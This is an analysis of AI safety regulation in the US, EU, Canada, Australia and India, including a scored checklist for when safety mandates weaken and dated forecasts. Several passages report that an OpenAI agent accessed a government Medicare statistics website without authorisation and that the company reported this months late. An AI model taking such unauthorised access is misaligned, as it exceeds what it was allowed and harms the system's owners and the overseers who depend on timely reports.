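| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | After the deal with Hochul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
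| Reportable incidents | Included thefts and unrequested behaviour that showed an increased risk | Mostly limited to incidents that cause death, injury or great damage |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervisor | Attorney general and the homeland security division | New office, paid for by developers; the attorney general still sues |

The change from spending to revenue favours companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that the change also leaves out some Chinese developers. According to Route Fifty, lawmakers restored the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could recover part of what the legislature gave up. Developers fund the office, so it is less exposed to budget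 cuts than most safety bodies.

Lobbyists argued for uniformity to get weaker rules. In City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC argued that copying California would create "a national standard". The political committee Leading the Future ran advertisements against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the advertisements claimed the bill would "crush jobs".

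In both California and New York, the legislature passed the stronger bill and the governor weakened or stopped it. These are only two cases, but governors answer for the whole state economy, and a company that threatens to move can put more pressure on them than on a single legislator. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026, saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

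### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their provisions must mainly concern federal spending or revenue. Senators therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. It still failed, because many Republicans wanted to keep state laws protecting children and artists, and Republican governors objected to losing their powers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

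Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, arguing that 50 sets of rules made compliance harder, especially for start-ups. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used indirect methods:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list laws it considered onerous and withhold some remaining broadband money from states that had them.
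- Federal regulators would consider national rules that might override state ones.
- White House advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order exempted child safety from the proposed federal law, much as the EU tightened its rules on nudifier apps while loosening others.

A basic difficulty for the lawsuits is that Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI that could override the states' laws. Federal lawyers can argue instead that state rules burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on pork, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. New York's act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which could help protect it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Free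 speech may be a stronger argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content, and developers could object to publishing safety frameworks on similar grounds.

The main test case was Colorado's 2024 law, which Trump's order criticised by name and which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The state had already postponed the law from February to June 2026 under pressure from business. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, describes a court fight over the law and notes that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. The site does not name its writers, so it is a weak source for the details.

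In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that offered a different bargain. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which also reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The audit requirement is stricter than Illinois's, but a safety group quoted by Roll Call still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

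By early December 2026, none of these attempts had produced a federal law overriding the three state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had contested every federal move since the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the election but says a federal standard is possible.

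### California's car standards

American environmental law has a formal way to resolve this conflict. Los Angeles had severe smog, and in 1966 California set the country's first limits on exhaust emissions. Carmakers feared having to build a different car for every state. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but made an exception for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done.

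California must ask the federal government for a waiver each time it sets a standard. The EPA has to grant it unless the state unreasonably found its standards to be at least as protective overall as the federal ones, the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or carmakers cannot feasibly comply in time.

Since 1977, other states with polluted air have been able to adopt California's standards. They have to give carmakers two years' notice and copy the standards exactly, so carmakers never face more than two sets of rules. More than a dozen states have adopted the standards, giving California's regulators influence over a large part of the national market.

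The arrangement worked well for smog but not for climate change. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas limits in 2008, arguing that global warming was not a problem particular to the state, and granted it in 2009 under President Obama. It withdrew a later waiver in 2019 under President Trump and restored it in 2022 under President Biden. In December 2024 it approved California's plan to end sales of most new petrol cars by 2035.

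In 2025 Congress revoked that waiver and two others for lorries, using a law that lets it cancel recent federal regulations with only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's adviser on procedure and the Government Accountability Office had both concluded that the law did not apply to waivers. Trump signed the measures on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

The changes before 2025 also unsettled companies. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to follow a compromise emissions standard while the federal government was loosening its own. They design cars years ahead, so they had reason to prefer a limit that would outlast the next election. The Justice Department investigated the agreement on antitrust grounds and later closed the investigation without action.

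California's case for regulating frontier AI is more like its case for regulating greenhouse gases than its case for regulating smog, because a catastrophe caused by a model would not be confined to the state. OpenAI made this argument in 2024, writing that federal agencies were best placed to manage the risk of AI-assisted weapons. California can reply that it can inspect the source of the risk because many of the developers work there. But AI has no equivalent of the 1967 exception that lets California set its own vehicle emission standards, and Congress could end the state's role with a single statute.

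### Small firms and binding rules

Complaints about a patchwork of state laws are partly justified. State legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and passed more than 100, by MultiState's count. A ten-person company that sells a hiring tool nationwide may need a lawyer to find out which laws apply. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers who advise companies, also describes an "emerging patchwork".

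The argument is much weaker against the three frontier laws. A start-up that builds on another company's model normally has no duties under them. A small company that trains a frontier model itself must publish basic information and report critical incidents, but the main penalties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Because the definition of a frontier model counts the original training as well as later changes, a small firm that modifies someone else's very large open model may not know whether it is covered.

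For large developers, the three laws overlap rather than conflict. They use almost the same definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states. Complying with all three still means extra filings, fees and audits, but companies of this size can afford them. Yet the 2026 draft would most clearly have suspended these laws, since it covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), while the start-up with the hiring tool might have gained little.

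As their supporters say, the state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier models, because federal testing is voluntary. Only California's law is in force so far, and the other two start in January. Its requirements are modest. None of the three laws lets a state stop a release, and the incident reports that companies file are exempt from public records requests. California's emergency office is due to publish its first anonymised summary of these reports on 1 January 2027, which will be the first official evidence of whether companies report anything.

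Losing even modest rules is a setback, because a state can strengthen an existing law more easily than it can start again. Illinois added audits to California's framework, just as other states relied on California's regulators for car standards. California and Illinois both prevent their own cities from building on state rules in this way. California overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves regulation of frontier models for the state.

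Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could pass such a law and give developers a single set of rules without lowering the protection that Illinois requires.

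## Predicting when AI safety will yield

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI but kept its rules for general-purpose models. California kept its frontier AI law while the federal government tried to override it. Predicting which duties will survive is harder than explaining these results afterwards, and it requires a list of conditions that two people would score the same way.

A safety mandate yields if, within two years of the day someone scores it, the government delays it, narrows it, makes it voluntary, cuts its funding or staff, hands it to a body with less reason to enforce it, or stops publishing its results. An official proposal for binding rules also counts as a mandate, and dropping it counts as yielding.

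### Eight conditions

The scorer answers these questions from public documents and gives the mandate one point for each answer that matches the second column.

| Question | Answer that protects safety | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Does the lead body's founding law or official mission put growth, industry or technology promotion first? | No | Moderate |
| 2. Can a public body outside the lead ministry legally block the ministry's decisions, or attach conditions to them, on safety grounds? | Yes | Strong |
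| 3. Has a legislature passed the duty, with a date from which firms must comply? | Yes | Moderate |
| 4. Does compliance depend on a standard, definition or authority that does not exist yet? | No | Weak |
| 5. Does a law require anyone to publish what safety tests or inspections find? | Yes | Weak |
| 6. Does the safety body have income that the government cannot cut in its next budget, such as a levy on firms? | Yes | Weak |
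| 7. In the past 12 months, has a minister or head of government ordered an inquiry into harm from a named AI system? | Yes | Moderate |
| 8. Can a chamber or a state legislature that the government does not control block a weakening, or pass binding AI rules of its own? | Yes | Moderate |

Only a second body's right to sign off on decisions has strong evidence behind it, meaning several studies of many decisions that point the same way. That evidence comes from American dam licences and wildlife consultations, and even there a committee of politicians cancelled the right for Gulf oil drilling in 2026. No Western government has yet given a second body such a right over AI.

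Several comparisons offer moderate evidence about when safety will yield, but they have other plausible explanations. Countries with climate ministries cut emissions faster, but they may have cared more about the climate to begin with. Acts of parliament were associated with lower emissions and executive orders were not, yet the EU moved a date that it had written into law. Germany's upper house softened a cut to solar payments, but both of the EU's lawmaking bodies agreed to delay the AI Act. Reforms of nuclear, aviation and offshore oil regulators followed disasters, but researchers seldom write about accidents that led to no reform.

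The three weak conditions are little more than reasonable guesses. The evidence that unfinished standards matter comes from the AI Act, but the EU also cut back company sustainability reporting, whose standards were ready. The evidence for publication is mostly interviews about Britain's climate committee. The evidence for protected funding is examples of underfunded agencies, but nobody has compared safety bodies that had their own income with similar ones that did not.

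The first question concerns a body's purpose rather than its competence, because a competent body can still work against safety. Campos and colleagues distinguish a state's capacity from its orientation, the direction in which it uses that capacity. A capable ministry can use its skill to build coal plants or data centres. One study in their review links better governance to lower emissions in emerging economies but higher emissions in advanced ones.

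They also stress political coalitions. Commitments without a coalition behind them erode, but the list omits coalitions because two readers would rarely agree on whether one is strong enough.

All eight conditions count equally. This is crude because the evidence behind them differs, but there are too few cases to estimate better weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that sums of equally weighted signs often predict nearly as well as carefully fitted formulas.

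The EU and California cases suggest that a mandate scoring two points or lower will yield. On 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission proposed its delay, the EU's high-risk rules scored two, one for having dates set in statute and one for the Parliament and Council's power to refuse a change. The EU's rules on general-purpose models scored three because firms already had a code of practice to follow. California's law scored at least four when Newsom signed it. The high-risk rules yielded, and the other two have held so far.

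This line is fragile because the EU's two sets of rules differ in only one answer, on the condition about standards, and the evidence for that condition is among the weakest on the list.

### Scoring Canada, Australia and India

These countries played no part in building the list, and each had a safety mandate of some kind.

- In 2022 Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger bill. It would have put duties on companies with "high-impact" systems.
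- In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight.
- On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public.

| Condition | Canada, December 2024 | Australia, August 2025 | India, 1 March 2024 |
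| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Lead body does not put growth first | 0 (industry department) | 0 (industry department) | 0 (technology ministry) |
| 2. Sign-off right elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 (the ministry itself would give permission) |
| 3. Dated statute | 0 (bill) | 0 (proposal) | 0 (advisory) |
| 4. Nothing essential missing | 0 (regulations unwritten) | 0 ("high-risk" still open) | 0 ("under-tested" undefined) |
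| 5. Duty to publish findings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Protected income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Recent inquiry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Second lawmaker | 1 (provinces) | 1 (Senate and states) | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Readers might dispute India's last answer, since Indian states have some powers relevant to AI, but one more point would not change the forecast. Based on the list, all three mandates should have yielded.

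India's government gave way within two weeks. After start-ups protested, the ministry replaced its advisory on 15 March 2024 with one that dropped the request for permission. India took its next big step in November 2025, when it issued guidelines under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for building up the AI industry. Hill (2025) describes their purpose as encouraging responsible adoption.

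Canada's bill died in early 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the technology sector had criticised the bill as potentially more restrictive than the EU's act, a difficult position for a middle power that wants to attract AI companies. Every unfinished bill dies when a session ends, so the government's choice not to bring this one back is better evidence that safety yielded to competitiveness.

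*AI for All, Details to Follow* (Geist, 2026) reports that Canada's national strategy of June 2026 contained no plans for AI-specific regulation. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had said the previous government "over-indexed" on regulatory plans. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises to build an advanced economy "on a foundation of trust and safety". *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), an analysis the law firm Fasken wrote for clients, concluded that the strategy's main focus was growth, with safety as a condition for that growth.

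Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails in August 2025, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). The National AI Plan dropped them that December. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this a major reversal. The government instead offered an A$30 million AI Safety Institute inside the industry department. It later also scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, March 2026).

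Australia's plan kept some protections against visible harm. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* lists criminal penalties for deepfake sexual images made without consent and possible further limits on "nudify" apps. Similarly, the EU added a ban on nudifier apps while delaying other rules.

### Hits and misses

All three forecasts came true, but this is only weak evidence for the list. Each forecast was that safety would yield, so someone who always predicted that would have done equally well. If 80 per cent of such half-formed mandates fail anyway, all three would fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Anyone scoring these countries in late 2026 also already knows the outcomes. The list still needs to be tested on a mandate that scores high, to see whether it holds.

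The scores of zero and one also depend on treating proposals as mandates. A proposal can hardly earn the third point and is unlikely to earn the fourth, so a draft has almost no chance of surviving by this list. That may be accurate, but a forecaster could predict almost as well by asking only whether the rule is law yet.

The clearest miss is Australia's later change of policy. On 15 July 2026, seven months after his government rejected binding AI rules, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* says that an Office of AI opened in the prime minister's department that day. Most of the standards concerned data centres' electricity and water and artists' control over their work, and safety was a small part.

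On 18 June, an AI agent from OpenAI took information without authorisation from a public website for Medicare statistics, but the company did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was too slow.

On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and legal standards for every frontier company that operates in Australia. Companies would have to keep security controls throughout a model's development, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents such as model behaviour that conflicts with the company's intentions. They would also have to allow independent evaluation, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations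 of an internal review, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

The list covers whether an existing mandate will last, but not when a government will create one. This matters because a mandate that yields may come back, as one did in Australia in under a year.

Canada shows the limits of the seventh condition. In February 2026 a shooter attacked people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. In September Solomon promised a regulator for large technology firms. According to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026), it could issue binding orders and fines of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue if its bill becomes law. Its work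 would include privacy and social media, while a separate framework for data centres is voluntary.

On frontier models, Canada has mostly pursued international talks. CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) described the plan in September. By November Canada had joined a safety declaration. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) quotes one reply to the question of how well voluntary standards work: "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge".

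OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian government's own system, and the government could see exactly what the company had failed to report. In Canada, the company's error was in how it handled information about a customer, which looks like a question of privacy and policing. This difference between the two incidents may matter. A narrower version of the condition would require the incident to expose a failure that the proposed safety rule would have addressed.

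The eighth condition is also too loose. Canada and Australia each earned a point because their provinces or states could have passed their own frontier laws, but that possibility did not protect the national proposals. American states mattered more because they had passed bills. A better condition would be that a second lawmaker has already introduced a bill with penalties. These changes are based on the results, so only new cases can test them.

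### Rival explanations

Ministers may simply have judged the risk small. This explanation fits Australia best. In 2025 the government argued that existing laws were enough. The mandatory standards it announced in July 2026 were mostly about data centres and artists' rights, and it announced a safety regulator only after learning in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, says, "Incidents of this nature were warnings months ago and are a reality now."

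Ignorance may not be the whole explanation. If it were, institutions would matter much less than information, and the right remedy would be better evidence for ministers. According to the same review, market incentives also push companies to develop capable systems quickly, and regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. The EU's lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules without claiming that faulty hiring or border systems had become less dangerous.

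Industry lobbying clearly played a part in Canada, New York and the EU. It is a weak alternative to the eight conditions as an explanation, though, because its success depends on the kind of decision a company is trying to change. A company can persuade a ministry to withdraw a draft far more easily than it can persuade two chambers to amend a law, and several of the conditions reflect that difference in difficulty. In Australia, the advice against guardrails came from a public economic adviser, so lobbying was not the only influence there.

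Governments can change course on AI safety without a change of governing party. A change of party explains the United States well, since President Trump revoked his predecessor's testing rules on his first day. But Labor was in office throughout Australia's reversals. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the government abandoned plans for a dedicated AI act in 2025 and then turned to mandatory rules in 2026. Britain's Labour government promised a frontier bill and then put it off. Canada's Liberals wrote AIDA and later declined to revive it, although by then they had a new prime minister and a new AI minister.

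Who holds the job may therefore matter more than which party governs. Australia also changed its industry minister between proposing guardrails and dropping them. The list has no condition for this, and adding one would be hard because a new minister can strengthen a mandate as easily as weaken it.

### Where the environmental comparison fails

Most of the evidence behind the eight conditions comes from environmental policy, which changes slowly. Sixteen months is a short delay for a rule about car exhausts, but an AI developer that releases a new version every two months would release eight in that time. Delay therefore does more harm in AI, and a condition such as a dated statute protects less if the rule describes a kind of system no longer in use.

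Speed can also help safety, because sudden harm can prompt governments to act. Albanese announced his regulator about two months after the Medicare breach became public. Damage from greenhouse gases builds up too gradually to make a prime minister phone one company's chief executive.

Another difference is that few firms build frontier models, so a government can question all of them quickly, which it cannot do with farmers. But these firms also race each other for a prize, unlike most polluters. The University of Chicago Harris School (2026) describes a model of this race by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which spending more on speed leaves a firm less to spend on safety. In the model, as more firms enter, each one spends a larger share on speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises.

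In a hypothetical example of the mechanism, two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which the winner collects only if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe costs each lab 200, whoever causes it. If both labs are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If only one goes fast, its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 15 per cent. If both go fast, each again has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent.

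| One lab's average result | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is careful | 37.5 | −21.5 |
| It goes fast | 46.5 | −12.5 |

Going fast is better for a lab whatever its rival does, so both go fast and both expect to lose 12.5. If a single fast lab still carries a 15 per cent risk, a lab that drops out does even worse and expects to lose 30. If a rule forced both to be careful, each would expect to gain 37.5.

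In the Harris model, too, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of the race has become negative, and they may gain from common rules. When there are few firms, giving them more resources can improve safety because they can pursue both competitiveness and safety. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could also make private rivals more cautious. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, especially that being first is enormously valuable.

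The same reasoning applies between countries, which threatens national safety mandates. A finance minister who thinks rival countries will go fast has the same reason as the lab to go fast.

### Security ministries as allies

AI safety sometimes has the military's support, which environment ministries rarely had. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, called AI an unprecedented threat and said it had issued more than 4,400 warnings in the past year, 80 per cent more than before. Two weeks later, the defence minister, Richard Marles, and the cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, both spoke when Albanese announced the regulator.

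ORF Middle East, a think tank, suggests that security rules are quicker to adopt because governments can often enforce security through existing computer security and data protection law. Safety rules may take years of consultation, as the EU's did. The think tank defines safety as concerning the unintended effects of a system that works as designed, and security as concerning outsiders who attack or misuse it.

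The Medicare breach looked like a security incident, but it was a safety failure because nobody had ordered the attack. The Australian review found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious activity but were not designed to recognise an incident like this, so officials were late to consider its wider implications. Security ministries can be powerful sponsors of safety and still miss failures that nobody intended.

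The AI Safety Institute in the industry department, not the security ministers, will assess companies' models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* described the institute's work alongside the aims of attracting investment and raising productivity. The new regulator will therefore depend for its evidence on a body whose parent department has a main purpose other than safety.

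### Companies that ask for rules

In the environmental cases, industry mostly resisted, with exceptions such as the four carmakers that made an emissions deal with California. Some people building frontier AI have asked for limits on it. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

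Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September.

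Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He has a point, since Anthropic can afford a three-month wait and a staff of resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and in the Harris model, fewer firms in the race also means less competition for those that remain. But the model explains equally well why a lab would sincerely want the rules. Both motives lead to the same proposal, so we cannot tell from the proposal alone which one is behind it.

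Companies' positions on particular bills are more informative than their general calls for regulation. Anthropic cautiously supported California's SB 1047 and OpenAI opposed it. The industry objected to the 90-day testing window before release in the draft of the June 2026 order. Amodei now proposes a wait of about the same length, but before development of the next model. A company's general call for regulation should not change a mandate's score, but its support for a bill with a date, a penalty and a regulator who can refuse would be worth recording, and might justify adding a ninth question if enough cases accumulate.

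Amodei's plan would earn the point that no Western government has earned yet, because a power to block training counts as a sign-off right if the body holding it does not report to an economic ministry.

### Five forecasts

The odds below are rough judgements, based on the list and adjusted where there is a reason. Readers can score them later by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then averaging the five squares. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

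| Event | Deadline | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring apply without another general postponement | 2 December 2027 | 60% |
| Australia's parliament passes a law requiring frontier developers to report safety incidents and allow independent evaluation | 31 December 2027 | 70% |
| Canada's parliament passes a law requiring frontier developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk | 31 December 2027 | 10% |
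| Congress enacts a law that overrides the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | 31 December 2027 | 15% |
| South Korea's science ministry imposes its first fine under the AI Basic Act | 31 December 2027 | 25% |

The European rules still score only two points, which would suggest another retreat. The date is more likely to hold than that score implies because the main excuse for delay may disappear. If the remaining standards arrive in time, the score rises to three. The last delay took eight months from proposal to publication, so on that schedule the Commission would have to propose another by early April 2027. The process can move faster, as when EU lawmakers postponed the company reporting rules in seven weeks. A narrower retreat is more likely. The Commission's review of its digital laws could cut the list of high-risk systems without changing the date, and the forecast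 that the date holds would then be correct even though the mandate had yielded.

Canada's odds are low because the government has an AI strategy but no AI law, and its AI minister, Solomon, thinks his predecessors planned too much regulation. In December 2026 he said the country urgently needed a global safety board (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). Campaigning for an international body gives the government a defensible reason to wait for it. The main reason to raise the estimate would be an incident like Australia's in a Canadian government system.

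An American override needs either 60 votes in the Senate or a large concession on safety, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Some Democrats might accept a federal standard at least as strict as Illinois's law, which is why the odds are not lower. Such a law would count as an override in the table, though it might not weaken protection.

South Korea's ministry does not have to start fining companies when its grace period ends. Even a strict ministry might go a year without fining anyone, because it can impose most fines only after a company ignores an order.

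Australia is the most useful of the five to watch. The government has said it expects to legislate its standards early in 2027 and has a large majority in the lower house, but it needs other parties' votes in the Senate. A parliamentary committee was also due to report on AI by 30 November 2026, emphasising innovation, productivity and barriers to adoption, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). If the law passes with a starting date, the mandate would score at least four points, for a lead office in the prime minister's department, the dated statute, the recent inquiry and the Senate. The inquiry point expires in September 2027. If the government then postponed the duties or shrank the regulator before the end of 2029, the list would have failed its first test on a mandate it rated as safe.
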